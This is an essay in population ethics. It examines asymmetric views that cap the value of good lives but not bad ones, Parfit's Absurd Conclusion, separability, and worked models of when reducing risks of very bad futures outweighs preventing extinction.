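A reader who posts as OscarD suggested a repair in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* A world's value would be its inhabitants' average welfare multiplied by a concave function of their number, except that worlds with negative welfare would count linearly. This is Ng's theory, changed only for worlds with negative welfare. OscarD presented it as a rough idea and said he still found the total view more likely.

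To test the proposal, we can give every good life a welfare of 1 and every bad life a welfare of −1, and apply the curve from the example to the number of people. When the average is negative, we multiply it by the number of people itself, which gives the net total. The table compares the proposal with the other two methods, with lives in billions.

| World | Separate | Joint | Average times numbers |
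|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: 9,900 good, 100 bad | −1 | 99 | 97 |
| World 2: 100 good | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 good, 1,000,000 bad | −999,900 | 0 | 0 |
| The same with 100 more good | −999,900 | 50 | 0.005 |
| The same with 100 more bad | −1,000,000 | −100 | −100 |

The proposal stops a few extra good lives from turning a balanced world into an excellent one, because they barely change the average and the population was already so large that the number of people had almost stopped mattering. But in the last two rows, adding 100 billion good lives to the balanced world raises its value by 0.005, while adding 100 billion bad lives lowers it by 100. A one-in-20,000 chance of the bad addition would therefore cancel out a near-certainty of the good one, which is a new oddity because neither would noticeably change what the world is like.

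The proposal also resembles joint aggregation in its implications for World 1. The suffering of 100 billion people lowers that world's value by about two points out of 99, because those people are only 1% of the population.

MacAskill agreed that the proposal avoids scale tipping, but he did not see much other difference between it and the essay's joint views. He listed three problems. The proposal is linear in practice unless it is applied only to the difference humanity makes. It violates separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice should not change which option is better. It also probably gives near-term extinction a very positive expected value. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses and said they were part of why he preferred the total view.

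The repair itself creates the problem with separability. A joint view satisfies separability when outcomes are certain, because adding the same people to both options changes both net totals by the same amount. It no longer does when outcomes are uncertain and options are compared by their average value. Aggregating good and bad lives separately also violates separability. Adding a billion good lives and half a billion bad ones to an empty world makes it better, but adding them to a world that already has 900 billion good lives makes it worse.

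### Whose lives count towards the ceiling?

The objection that such views are linear in practice applies to every theory with a ceiling. If the ceiling is on the value of the whole universe, the total has to include all the animals and people who have ever lived, and any aliens. Everything humanity could do may then cover only a short stretch of the curve, and a short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight.

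*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves a more exact result for theories like Ng's. If the population that a choice cannot affect is large enough, these theories rank the options as a theory would that adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below that population's average. Adding happy people then makes things worse if they are less happy than that average.

Joint and separate aggregation also have very different implications when they are linear in practice. Suppose 9,900 billion good lives already exist elsewhere, and humanity's own future is small by comparison. On the joint view, a good human life adds very little and a bad one subtracts equally little, so in practice we should compare options by their net totals, as on the total view. On the separate view, another billion good lives add about 0.0001 and another billion bad ones subtract 1. This view is also linear,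 but it takes about ten thousand good lives to outweigh one bad one, which is close to negative utilitarianism. On this view, learning that the good lives elsewhere exist would give us far less reason to create happy people but no less reason to prevent misery.

To avoid this, one can apply the curve only to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that such theories violate stochastic dominance, which here means they can imply that we should reject an option that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain a net 100 billion good lives or nothing. Some action would create 110 billion good lives if the rest is empty and 100 billion bad ones if it is not. Without the action, the universe's net total is equally likely to be 0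 or 100 billion good lives. With it, the total is equally likely to be 0 or 110 billion, which looks like an improvement. But if we apply the example curve to humanity's contribution alone, the action is equally likely to score 52 or −100, so we should not take it.

### Moments, lives or civilisations

Another reason OscarD doubted separate aggregation is that we have to decide which units to classify as good or bad before we can total each group. The units might be moments of experience, whole lives, or even galaxies, and he saw no obvious way to choose. Joint aggregation avoids this problem because the net total is the same however we group the units.

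If a view aggregates good and bad separately, whether it counts lives or experiences can matter more than where it caps the good. Suppose 1,000 billion people have happy lives with some pain in them. Each person's good experiences are worth 1.2 and their bad ones −0.2, for a net welfare of 1. If we count lives, there are 1,000 billion good ones and no bad ones, and the world scores 91. If we count experiences, the good ones total 1,200 billion and score 92, while the bad ones subtract 200, so the world scores −108, which is much worse than extinction even though nobody has a bad life.

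Larger units have the opposite effect. If World 1 consists of many planets, each with 99 good lives for every bad one, then every planet is good on balance. Counting by planet, we would therefore count nothing as bad, and World 1 would score about 99. Counting a whole civilisation as one item is the same as joint aggregation.

Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, which keeps separate accounts of good and bad, considers three options. The view could combine whole lives, it could combine the events that make up a person's welfare (such as experiences and achievements), or it could combine events into lives and then lives into a world. MacAskill prefers events partly because, if his theory combined whole lives, it would favor helping people with very unusual lives over helping people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off and would benefit more. This problem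 arises because the theory rewards variety, so the example function, which ignores how similar lives are, doesn't have it. Even events are not obviously basic, since a creative insight during a headache, the draft's example, could count as one good experience or as a very good one and a bad one.

Lives seem the best unit for a theory that only counts numbers. Many healthy years can make up for the painful operation that made them possible, but only for the person who had it. This is a reason to combine good and bad within lives but not across them, and it answers OscarD's worry that any unit would be arbitrary.

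This reason fails if the boundaries between persons have no deep moral importance, as MacAskill suggests when he defends the value of variety. In Forethought's replies to comments on the Saturation View, he considers treating all beings as parts of one collective person. This idea also seems to support joint aggregation, because if we are all one person, someone else's happiness can compensate for my misery as my own later happiness can.

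### Where the focus on bad futures is strongest

Suppose a future has a million billion lives and 1% of them are bad. With joint aggregation, it scores 99.99, and removing all the suffering would add almost nothing to the score. With the average-times-numbers proposal, it scores 98. With separate aggregation and no floor, it scores about −9,900. All three methods imply that a future with far more bad lives than good ones would be a catastrophe, but only separate aggregation implies that this mostly happy future would be one too.

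Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reaches a similar result by considering a future in which groups with different values bargain and sometimes carry out threats. For instance, a group might create things that its rivals consider terrible because those rivals refused to give up resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that carrying out such threats uses up a small but meaningful fraction of all resources. On a joint view with a ceiling, a mostly great future is still likely if bads do not weigh very heavily against goods. On a separate view with a floor as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, the future is worth at most about zero, and if there is no floor, it is probably worse than extinction.

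Separate aggregation without a floor therefore gives the strongest support to a focus on bad futures, and counting experiences instead of lives strengthens it further. People who aggregate separately have to worry not only about futures in which suffering outweighs happiness, which should be the main concern for those who aggregate jointly, but also about the suffering in any very large future, even one that nearly all its inhabitants are glad to live in.

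## Can a good world become bad just by growing?

The oldest objection to asymmetric views is that they make some mostly happy futures terrible merely because those futures are large. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, found this problem while looking for "Theory X", a theory that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and have acceptable implications elsewhere. One candidate began with the Limited Quantity View, on which it is worse if a period such as a century contains a smaller net sum of happiness than it might have, unless the smaller sum is above some limit. Parfit thought most people who accept this view would say that a world of several billion people has practically reached the limit.

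### From two hells to the Absurd Conclusion

Parfit imagines two hells to show that the same limit cannot apply to suffering. In one, ten innocent people suffer great agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million people do, for fifty years minus a day. The second hell seems far worse. Parfit found a limit on the badness of agony much less plausible than even the Repugnant Conclusion, so his candidate theory limits only the good.

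This is a problem because even wonderful lives can contain some intense suffering. If the value of happiness has reached its limit and the badness of suffering has no limit, then a large enough population of people who live far better than we do would be worse than ten billion people who live as we do now. Parfit calls this the Ridiculous Conclusion. To avoid it, he distinguishes "compensated" suffering, which occurs in a life worth living, from "uncompensated" suffering, which does not. On his view, adding someone whose life is worth living does not make the world worse even if they sometimes suffer, though it would be better if they suffered less. In effect, he counts bad lives instead of bad experiences, as the example function does.

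But some lives are not worth living. Parfit imagines a population many times the size of ours, on Earth-like planets that have drifted into the Solar System. Almost everyone lives far better than people do today. One person in every ten billion has a disease that causes so much suffering that their life is not worth living. Nobody benefits from their suffering, and the others do what they can to relieve it. This population still has fewer such people than the actual world, so it is clearly better than ours. Now suppose it grows while the proportions stay the same. The extra happy lives add nothing, because their value has reached its limit, but each new victim makes things worse by as much as the last. If the population is large enough, it would be better if nobody lived in that century.

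Parfit compares this crowded century with a long future in which exactly the same lives are spread over very many centuries, with ten billion people living at a time. The theory implies the Absurd Conclusion, that the crowded century is very bad and the long future is very good.

We can reproduce it by applying the example function to each century separately and adding up the results. If 10^22 people all live in one century, and one in ten billion of them (1,000 billion in total) has a wretched life, the good lives are worth almost 100 and the bad ones subtract 1,000, so the score is about −900. If the same people are spread over a trillion centuries, with ten billion in each, every century has one wretched life and scores about 9, so the total is about nine trillion.

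Parfit could not believe this, and he blamed the asymmetry between limited goodness and unlimited badness. But the contrast between the crowded century and the long future also depends on giving each century its own limit on goodness.

### One limit per century, or one for all time

There are independent reasons not to evaluate the world century by century. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, criticise a theory that adds up the average welfare of each generation, and two of their objections also apply to a separate limit for each century. One is that, under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of distant events, and so about whether two people in far-apart galaxies live in the same century. A future's value would then depend on the speed of whoever evaluates it, unless one observer's clock is somehow the morally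 correct one.

The other objection is that moving people between periods can count as an improvement even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose each century has a separate limit, and G in the example function stands for units of wellbeing instead of lives. A century with 200 units scores about 67. If half of its people were born a century later, and everyone were 10% worse off, each of the two centuries would have 90 units and score about 47, for a total of about 95.

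An asymmetric view therefore works better if it applies one curve to the whole of history. Timing then makes no difference, so the crowded century and the long future both score about −900. This removes the contrast that Parfit found absurd, but only because the long future now counts as terrible too.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, think this is hardly less absurd. They point out that adding groups with exactly the same mix of lives could make a very good population very bad. It might be good that there is life on Earth, despite the suffering here, but bad if there were also life on many other planets, even if the lives there were no worse than those here.

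### Adding identical planets

A hypothetical planet with 100 billion inhabitants, 1% of whom have bad lives, scores 49 on the example function. The table shows how this score changes as we add identical planets. It also gives scores on the total view and on a view without a ceiling, where the value of good lives is the square root of their number in billions.

| Planets | Total lives (billions) | Bad lives (billions) | Example function | √G − B | Total view |
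|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 98 |
| 9 | 900 | 9 | 81 | 21 | 882 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | −1 | −0.5 | 9,800 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | −900 | −685 | 98,000 |

On the example function, the score peaks at about 900 billion lives, where another good life adds only one ninety-ninth of what another bad life subtracts. Since there are 99 good lives for every bad one, the gains and losses from further growth cancel out. Beyond the peak, every additional planet lowers the score, and just before the hundredth planet the civilisation becomes worse than extinction.

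Making bad lives rarer only delays the point at which a growing world contains 100 billion of them, more than any number of good lives can offset. If one life in a thousand is bad, the world reaches that point at about 10^14 lives. With Parfit's proportion of one in ten billion, it does so at about 10^21 lives, which is a thousandth of the 10^24 future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. A future of that estimated size with Parfit's proportion of wretched lives would score about −99,900.

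A good world can become bad by growing even if the value of good lives has no ceiling, although Parfit presents the problem as a conflict between limited goodness and unlimited badness. On the square-root view, the same mix of good and bad lives is worse than extinction once the population exceeds 9,900 billion. At exactly that size, the 9,801 billion good lives are worth 99, and the 99 billion bad lives cancel that out.

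One of Parfit's own illustrations has the same result. He notes that if the first good life is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. If every hundredth life is bad and subtracts 1, a population of 700 is slightly better than nothing, but one of 800 is worse than nothing.

Extra good lives can add less and less value without growth turning a good world bad. Suppose each extra good life always added at least a tenth as much value as the first. Then 99 good lives would add at least 9.9 times as much as the first, more than enough to make up for one bad life, and growth could turn a good world bad only if more than one life in eleven were bad. The views that face this problem for every mix of good and bad lives, however good the mix, are those on which the value of an extra good life eventually falls towards zero.

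### Separability

The original planet doesn't change when the others appear, and its inhabitants may never learn of them. So why should adding another planet of the same kind make things better when there is already one, but worse when there are already nine?

Separability rules out a good world becoming bad just by growing. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* defines it as the condition that, for any populations X, Y and Z, X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y. Here Z is the people the choice does not affect.

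On a separable theory, adding identical planets can't improve the world at first and later make it worse. The example function ranks two planets above one. If we add another planet to both sides, separability implies that three planets are better than two. Adding one more to both sides makes four better than three, and so on. But the example function scores nine planets at 80.9 and ten at 80.8, so it isn't separable.

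Could a cleverer formula limit the good and remain separable? Tarsney and colleagues cite a result that makes this very difficult. The result combines separability with four other assumptions:

- it does not matter which person has which life;
- any two populations are comparable;
- making people better off, while the same people exist, makes the world better;
- small changes in welfare do not cause jumps in value.

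Together, these imply that the value of a world is the sum of the values of its lives, where each life's value depends only on its own welfare. A miserable life can then count for ten times as much as a happy one, but the billionth happy life must add as much value as the first if both are equally happy. An asymmetric view therefore has to reject separability or one of the other assumptions.

Rejecting separability brings back the worry that the value of having a child would depend on the ancient Egyptians, a version of an objection that Jeff McMahan raised in 1981. Tarsney and colleagues add that this value should not depend on this year's cicadas either, or on aliens too far away to contact within a human lifetime.

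They do not think every exception to separability is this implausible. If a child would be much worse off than everyone else in her community, her neighbours' welfare might reasonably matter because she would live among them. But the planets in the example need not have any contact with one another. A supporter of an asymmetric view could reply that similarity is also a morally significant relation. If variety is valuable, as MacAskill argues, the happy people on the tenth planet might add less because nine planets like theirs already exist. This gives a reason for the dependence, but it still allows unknown strangers to reduce the value of our lives. Good lives elsewhere in the universe may already have brought the total close to the ceiling.

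Keeping separability also has a drawback. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) examines the rule that adding a better-off group to a population should always be at least as good as adding a worse-off one. It shows that a strong version of this rule is equivalent to a form of separability, and that the rule leads to a weaker kind of Repugnant Conclusion. Under this conclusion, a large enough population whose members are only slightly above some critical level of wellbeing can be better than one whose members have excellent lives. Some people will not find this very repugnant if the critical level is high enough.

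### Ways of answering the objection

Tim Mulgan (2001), in *What's really wrong with the Limited Quantity View*, holds that Parfit's argument does not refute that view but that a new and more general objection does. He thinks this objection also defeats a broad range of other utilitarian theories.

The Limited Quantity View does not lead to the Absurd Conclusion on its own. Parfit defined it in terms of a net sum of happiness, which suggests joint aggregation, with the suffering subtracted before the limit applies. On this calculation, the crowded century is worth almost 100, since its 1,000 billion wretched lives cancel only a tiny fraction of its happy ones. The long future still scores far more, but neither is bad. Adding planets is not a problem either, because with 99 good lives for every bad one, each new planet raises the net total and therefore the score.

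Parfit rules out this response by adding that other people's happiness cannot make a wretched life any less bad for the world. Supporters of joint aggregation have to deny that, and they give up most of the worry about suffering in large, mostly happy futures. The worry and the growth objection both arise because bad lives keep adding disvalue after good lives have almost stopped adding value, so anyone who keeps the worry at full strength also faces the objection.

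Some people would be content to do so. If 1% of the people on a hundred planets are miserable, there are 100 billion miserable people, about as many as the whole population of one of those planets. They are easy to forget because the percentage is small. Simon Knutsson (2024) rejects the idea that securing enormous happy populations is paramount. He also denies that making well-off people even better off can counterbalance someone else's negative welfare.

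But this reply does not fit the example function very well. On that function, a single planet with a billion miserable inhabitants is good, and those people suffer as much as anyone on the hundredth planet. If other people's happiness cannot make up for misery, it cannot do so on the first planet either. Defending the function's verdicts on both one planet and a hundred requires believing that the first good lives give a world something important enough to make up for a billion miserable ones, and that later good lives add little more of it. That position is coherent, but it needs an account of what this important thing is, and saying only that the suffering is real does not provide one.

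Parfit thought we should remove the limit on goodness instead. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without a limit, he considered a "Valueless Level", below which extra lives do not make the world better even if they are worth living. But the growth problem then returns, because if nearly everyone lives just below that level and one person in ten billion is wretched, a large enough future is worse than no future. Raising the level makes this result harder to accept, and lowering it brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion.

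Parfit later held that extra good lives never lose value, which he called the Simple View. This view removes the asymmetry behind both absurd conclusions but, as Beard and Kaczmarek note, it also makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid.

The total view accepts that conclusion, and some of its defenders say that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds. Mulgan (2002) argues in *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion* that this defense fails. The total view also implies that, for any world in which ten billion people live in excruciating agony, there is a worse world in which a vast number of people have lives almost worth living. If lives just above zero are quite pleasant, then lives just below zero are not so bad, which makes it even harder to believe that any number of them could be worse than ten billion lives of agony. But this is no reason to prefer an asymmetric view that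 adds up negative wellbeing without limit, because that view also ranks the second world as worse.

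## When does preventing very bad futures matter more than preventing extinction?

Someone could accept an asymmetric view, including its awkward consequences for growing worlds, and still think humanity should worry about extinction first. Very bad futures may be much worse than extinction, but they may also be much less likely. A model with only three outcomes can show how badness and probability trade off.

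### A threshold for survival

Suppose humanity either goes extinct, which has a value of 0, or survives. Survival leads to a good future worth M or, with probability s, to a very bad one worth −D. The expected value of survival is

(1 − s)·M − s·D = M − s·(M + D)

so it is positive only if

s < M/(M + D)

On the example function, the total value of good lives can never exceed 100. If we generously assume that every good future reaches this limit, M is 100. If the very bad future contains a million billion bad lives and no good ones, D is 1,000,000 and the threshold is 100/1,000,100, or 1 in 10,001. When s is above this threshold, survival has a negative expected value, even if it almost always leads to the best possible future.

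If the very bad future contains only 100 billion bad lives, D is 100 and the threshold is one half. Survival then has positive expected value if the good future is more likely than the bad one. The value function is the same in both cases, and only the size of the bad future has changed.

The table gives the threshold for four numbers of future lives, including Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate (10^14) and main estimate (10^24). In the column for the example function, the good future's value is at the ceiling, while in the other two columns the good future has as many lives as the bad one.

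| Lives in the very bad future | Example function | Logarithmic view, no ceiling | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2.4 | 1 in 2 |
| 10^14 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 146 | 1 in 2 |
| 10^15 (a million billion) | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 1,087 | 1 in 2 |
| 10^24 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 330 billion | 1 in 2 |

The threshold can be tiny even without a ceiling, because it depends only on how many times larger D is than M. In an illustration in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the best feasible future scores 1 on an asymmetric view and the worst scores −10,000. This is the same ratio as in the case with a million billion bad lives, so the threshold is again 1 in 10,001.

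The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) contains an earlier version of the condition. It compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, some of which are terrible. The tickets are worth buying only if the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is higher than one's "normative exchange rate", which is how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. On the example function, this rate rises with the number of lives and is about 10,000 when we compare a million billion good lives with a million billion bad ones.

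Real futures come in more than two kinds, but the formula still works if M is the average value of the futures better than extinction and −D is the average value of those worse than it. People who aggregate goods and bads separately count more futures as worse than extinction, so they will have a higher s than people who aggregate them jointly, even if everyone makes the same predictions.

M could also be much lower than 100. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe and good lives elsewhere have already brought its value to 99, a good future for humanity can add at most 1, and the threshold falls to about one in a million.

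### Three changes in probability

The threshold tells us whether survival is good in expectation. To decide what to work on, we need to know how much we gain by moving a small probability p from one outcome to another:

- from extinction to survival, the gain is p·(M − s·(M + D)), since the survivors may still end up in the very bad future;
- from the very bad future to the good one, it is p·(M + D);
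- from the very bad future to extinction, it is p·D.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, s is 1 in 100,000, and M and D are 100 and 1,000,000 as before. Survival is then worth about 90, because the small risk of the very bad future lowers its value by about 10 from the maximum, M. The overall probability of the very bad future is 90% of 1 in 100,000, or nine in a million.

| Change | Gain per unit of probability | Probability that could be moved | Gain from moving all of it |
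|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to survival | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Very bad future to good future | 1,000,100 | 0.000009 | 9 |
| Very bad future to extinction | 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | 9 |

Moving a unit of probability from the very bad future to the good one is worth about 11,000 times as much as moving a unit from extinction to survival. But the very bad future is also about 11,000 times less likely than extinction, so eliminating either risk raises expected value by about 9.

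On the example function, replacing the very bad future with a wonderful one gains only 100 more than replacing it with an empty world, out of about a million. Almost all of the gain comes from preventing the suffering. But raising the risk of extinction regardless of how the future would otherwise go does harm on this function. It would replace good futures 99,999 times out of 100,000, and would lose 90 per unit of probability. To gain a million per unit, it would have to prevent only the futures that were going to be terrible.

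If the very bad future can't be prevented, reducing the number of victims still helps. In the example function, badness is proportional to the number of victims, so halving that number is worth half as much as preventing the future altogether.

### Stakes, probability and tractability

The two risks are equally important in the example because I chose the value of s that makes them so. If e is the risk of extinction, removing all of it is worth e·(M − s·(M + D)), and turning every very bad future into a good one is worth (1 − e)·s·(M + D). These are equal when

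s = e·M/(M + D)

which is the survival threshold multiplied by the risk of extinction. With a 10% extinction risk, very bad futures become the larger problem once s passes about 1 in 100,000, although survival remains good in expectation until s reaches 1 in 10,001. If s is 1 in 20,000, for example, survival is worth about 50. Removing all extinction risk would add 5, and removing all risk of the very bad future would add 45.

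These figures are for eliminating each risk entirely, which nobody can do. In practice, the priority depends on what share of each risk a given amount of effort would remove. In the original example, removing 1% of either risk is worth 0.09. The factor of 11,000 would apply only if the same effort could reduce the probability of either outcome by the same absolute amount. That is a very demanding assumption, because cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.999% is a larger absolute reduction than eliminating the risk of the very bad future.

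So a high value per unit of probability is weak evidence that a problem deserves more effort, and a high probability is not conclusive either. A reader commenting on *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, a short post about how the spread of possible futures affects priorities, points out that a high risk of extinction lowers the expected value of the future and that the risk's tractability is what matters. In the model, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 0.9 whether the risk starts at 10% or 50%. A higher starting risk favours work on extinction only if it makes a percentage point easier to remove, which it may well do.

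There is little agreement about how easy it is to prevent very bad futures. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that avoiding whole classes of bad outcomes could be easier than creating vast happiness without vast suffering, which it compares to hitting a bull's-eye. It also expects to find easy opportunities because so few people have looked for them. But the first argument compares preventing bad futures with creating excellent ones. Preventing extinction doesn't require creating an excellent future, so it could still be easier than either.

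MacAskill is more pessimistic, noting that many people who focus on s-risks have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to reduce them. This is one reason he suspects, without much confidence, that work on making good futures better should generally come first. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, asks how much suffering we could prevent and how much happiness we could create with additional resources. He thinks this is better than asking how much of each the future will contain, because that question makes reducing extinction risk seem like the default option.

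### When one action changes both risks

The model treats the risk of extinction and the quality of survival as separate, but many actions affect both. With the figures above, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.9 to expected value, while raising s by one in a million subtracts about the same amount. A project that helps prevent extinction could therefore do more harm than good if it also raises s, even by an amount too small to measure.

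The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that disaster shelters, for example, may help humanity survive a catastrophe but lead to a worse future on average if the survivors rebuild with worse values or get into worse arms races. Greater global stability, by contrast, plausibly improves both the chances of survival and the future that follows.

Even without side effects, the worlds we save from extinction may not be typical. MacAskill discusses an argument by Philip Trammell that a world in need of saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so we should expect a worse future there than in a world that was never in danger. On an asymmetric view, this difference could matter a great deal. Suppose s is 1 in 100,000 on average but 1 in 10,000 in the worlds that would have ended without our help. Survival is then worth 90 on average, but in the rescued worlds it is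 worth 100 − 100.01 = −0.01.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, reaches a similar practical conclusion without using expected value or assuming a ceiling on the value of good lives. He argues that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that do not increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. The victims of a very bad future, he argues, would not have consented to the risk, and they would not benefit if things went well, because a happy future would contain different individuals. He thinks it is especially hard to justify exposing some people to a risk of extreme harm to create happiness for others.

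### Three claims that people often run together

One can take the calculation to support three different claims: that preventing very bad futures deserves more effort at the margin, that survival is bad in expectation, and that very bad futures outweigh everything else.

To show that very bad futures deserve more effort at the margin, we need to know what additional effort would achieve. Suppose it would remove a fraction a of the risk of extinction if we spent it there, or a fraction b of the risk of a very bad future. Work on very bad futures is better if

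b·(1 − e)·s·(M + D) > a·e·(M − s·(M + D))

In the original example, the condition holds whenever b is greater than a. If s is 1 in 20,000, it holds whenever b is more than a ninth of a. In both cases, survival can be well worth having. The condition doesn't require an asymmetric view, since people who accept the total view can also find that their money is better spent on a neglected risk of a terrible future. It only becomes much easier to meet, though, when D is many times larger than M.

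Whether survival is bad in expectation depends only on whether s is above the threshold, not on what we can do about it. This assumes that extinction has a value of 0, which may be wrong if, as a note in Forethought's essay suggests, aliens would settle our part of the universe in humanity's absence and might create something even worse. If survival is bad in expectation, reducing extinction risk has negative value in the model, so any feasible way of making the future less terrible is better. The model doesn't settle whether anyone should then prefer extinction.

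The claim that very bad futures outweigh everything else requires much more than a large D. In the worked example, the risk of a very bad future lowers expected value by 9, which is a lot but no more than the risk of extinction does. If there is no limit to how bad a future can be, D can be as large as we like, but this matters only if the probabilities don't shrink faster than D grows. A future that is ten times as bad but a hundred times less likely contributes a tenth as much to expected value. The claim also requires trusting expected value when s is extremely small, and believing that additional effort remains useful after people have taken the best opportunities.

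In Baumann's analysis, the case for focusing on s-risks rests on caring about the long-term future, giving priority to suffering, and believing that the best way to reduce suffering is to prevent the worst outcomes. He accepts moderate versions of all three premises and concludes that more work on s-risks is valuable, but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work. This is a version of the claim about additional effort, and someone who thinks survival is good can accept it.

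### When a vast good future can balance a vast bad one

On the total view, a million billion good lives add 1,000,000 in value, and the same number of bad lives subtract as much. If we keep the 10% extinction risk and the 1-in-100,000 value of s, removing all extinction risk adds about 100,000, while removing all risk of the very bad future adds 18. Preventing the very bad future matters more only when s exceeds 5%. If a bad life counted for ten times as much as a good one, this threshold would fall to about 0.9%, regardless of how large both futures were.

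So the total view usually favours preventing extinction over preventing very bad futures, but only if the good future is likely to be vast. In Forethought's illustration, a happy civilisation that stays in the solar system scores 0.0001 on the total view, and the worst feasible future scores −1. If that small civilisation were the only possible good future, the threshold for survival would be 0.0001/1.0001, or 1 in 10,001, the same as on the example function with a million billion bad lives. Someone who holds the total view and expects humanity to stay small if things go well but spread widely if they go badly should therefore worry about very bad futures as much as someone who accepts the example function.

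The total view and the example function disagree more about mixed futures. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. On the total view, the unhappy beings lower the future's value by one part in ten billion. On the example function, the future's value is about −10^16. Someone who holds the total view would count this future among the good outcomes that survival makes possible, whereas someone who accepts the example function would include it in s.

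*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) models both vast good and vast bad futures, so the two views can be compared on the same predictions. In these futures, ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, either in extraordinary happiness or in unremitting misery. The long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the long miserable one 1 in 10 million, and extinction within a century 1%. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a middling future worth about as much as ten years of extraordinary happiness for a population of today's size.

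Suppose each life lasts a century, so that each of the long futures contains 100 million units of a billion lives each. On the total view, the happy future adds 1,000 to expected value, the miserable one subtracts 10, and the middling one adds about 1. The total is roughly 990, so preventing extinction is clearly good. On the example function, the happy future adds only 0.001, because its value is close to 100 instead of 100 million. The middling future still adds about 1 if we count only its net wellbeing, and the miserable one still subtracts 10. The total is then about −9, even though the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one.

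Pettigrew keeps the total view and changes the rule for choosing under uncertainty. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which risk-averse people give extra weight to the worst outcomes and less to the best. With moderate risk aversion, the 1-in-100,000 chance of the long happy future counts as only about 1 in 32 million, while the 1-in-10-million chance of the long miserable one counts as about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future then outweighs the happy one, so hastening extinction ranks above preventing it. People can therefore prioritize averting very bad futures over preventing extinction without believing that additional good lives ever add less value.

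But *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues that, even if strong risk aversion were justified, directly reducing the risks humanity will face might be better than hastening its end. On the total view, if the two long futures are equally large, turning the miserable one into the happy one is worth twice as much as replacing it with extinction.

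## Does an unlimited downside let tiny risks decide everything?

The claim that very bad futures outweigh everything else relies on expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. Many people distrust expected value in such cases because it leads to fanaticism, and avoiding fanaticism is one of the main reasons for limiting how good an outcome can be. If the bad has no limit, this prevents fanaticism about good outcomes but not about bad ones.

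### Promises and threats

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering Pascal a coin flip. If the coin lands on heads, humanity lives in bliss on a vast number of planets. If it lands on tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan repeats the offer. Pascal could accept 20 million times before the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, but the chance that the coin ever lands on heads is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Satan makes up for this by promising a thousand googolplex happy planets. Pascal thinks value adds up without limit, so he accepts, and the almost certain result is a billion years of torture.

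If the value of good outcomes has a ceiling, Pascal can refuse the mugger's offer. On the example function, no number of happy planets can add more than 100, and a one-in-a-googolplex chance of 100 is worth practically nothing. Forethought's draft on the Saturation View gives the general rule that a guaranteed outcome beats any gamble between a better outcome and nothing if the chance of winning is smaller than the guaranteed outcome's share of the maximum value. Since the maximum here is 100, a guaranteed future worth 1, or about a billion good lives, is better than any such gamble with less than a 1% chance of success.

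But Satan could make threats instead of promises. Suppose he offers a future at the ceiling, but with a one-in-a-billion risk that he will create only lives of suffering. By the survival threshold from the previous section, the offer is worse than extinction if there are more than about 10^20 victims. If the risk is a thousand times smaller, that number is a thousand times larger. However small the risk, enough victims would make extinction better than a near-certain utopia.

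Pascal should even accept guaranteed suffering to avoid such a risk. If his only alternative to the one-in-a-billion risk is a guaranteed trillion bad lives, which have a value of −1,000, he should choose those lives when the risk involves more than about 1.1 × 10^21 victims.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, distinguishes positive fanaticism, about tiny chances of great goods, from negative fanaticism, about tiny chances of great losses. He says it is natural, though not logically inevitable, for the two to go together. On an asymmetric view with a ceiling, they come apart, and only the negative kind remains. (On one without a ceiling, like the logarithmic view in the first table, both remain.)

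The total view is fanatical about both good and bad outcomes, so an equally likely chance of 10^20 good lives would cancel out the one-in-a-billion risk of 10^20 bad ones. Capping the value of good outcomes removes the fanaticism about them, but then nothing can cancel out the risk, since even a guaranteed utopia is not enough. MacAskill concludes that, given reasonable probabilities, someone who limits the value of the good but not the bad and maximizes expected value should be fanatically devoted to preventing the worst outcomes.

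### The Fanatical Reverse Very Repugnant Conclusion

MacAskill's most extreme example compares two futures. In one, a billion galaxies are certain to be full of suffering. In the other, a billion times as many galaxies are certain to be full of bliss, but there is also a tiny chance that a very large number of people will have lives slightly too bad to be worth living. The chance is one in Graham's number, which has too many digits to write out in the observable universe. If bad lives add up without limit, the future full of suffering is better as long as enough people are at risk in the other one.

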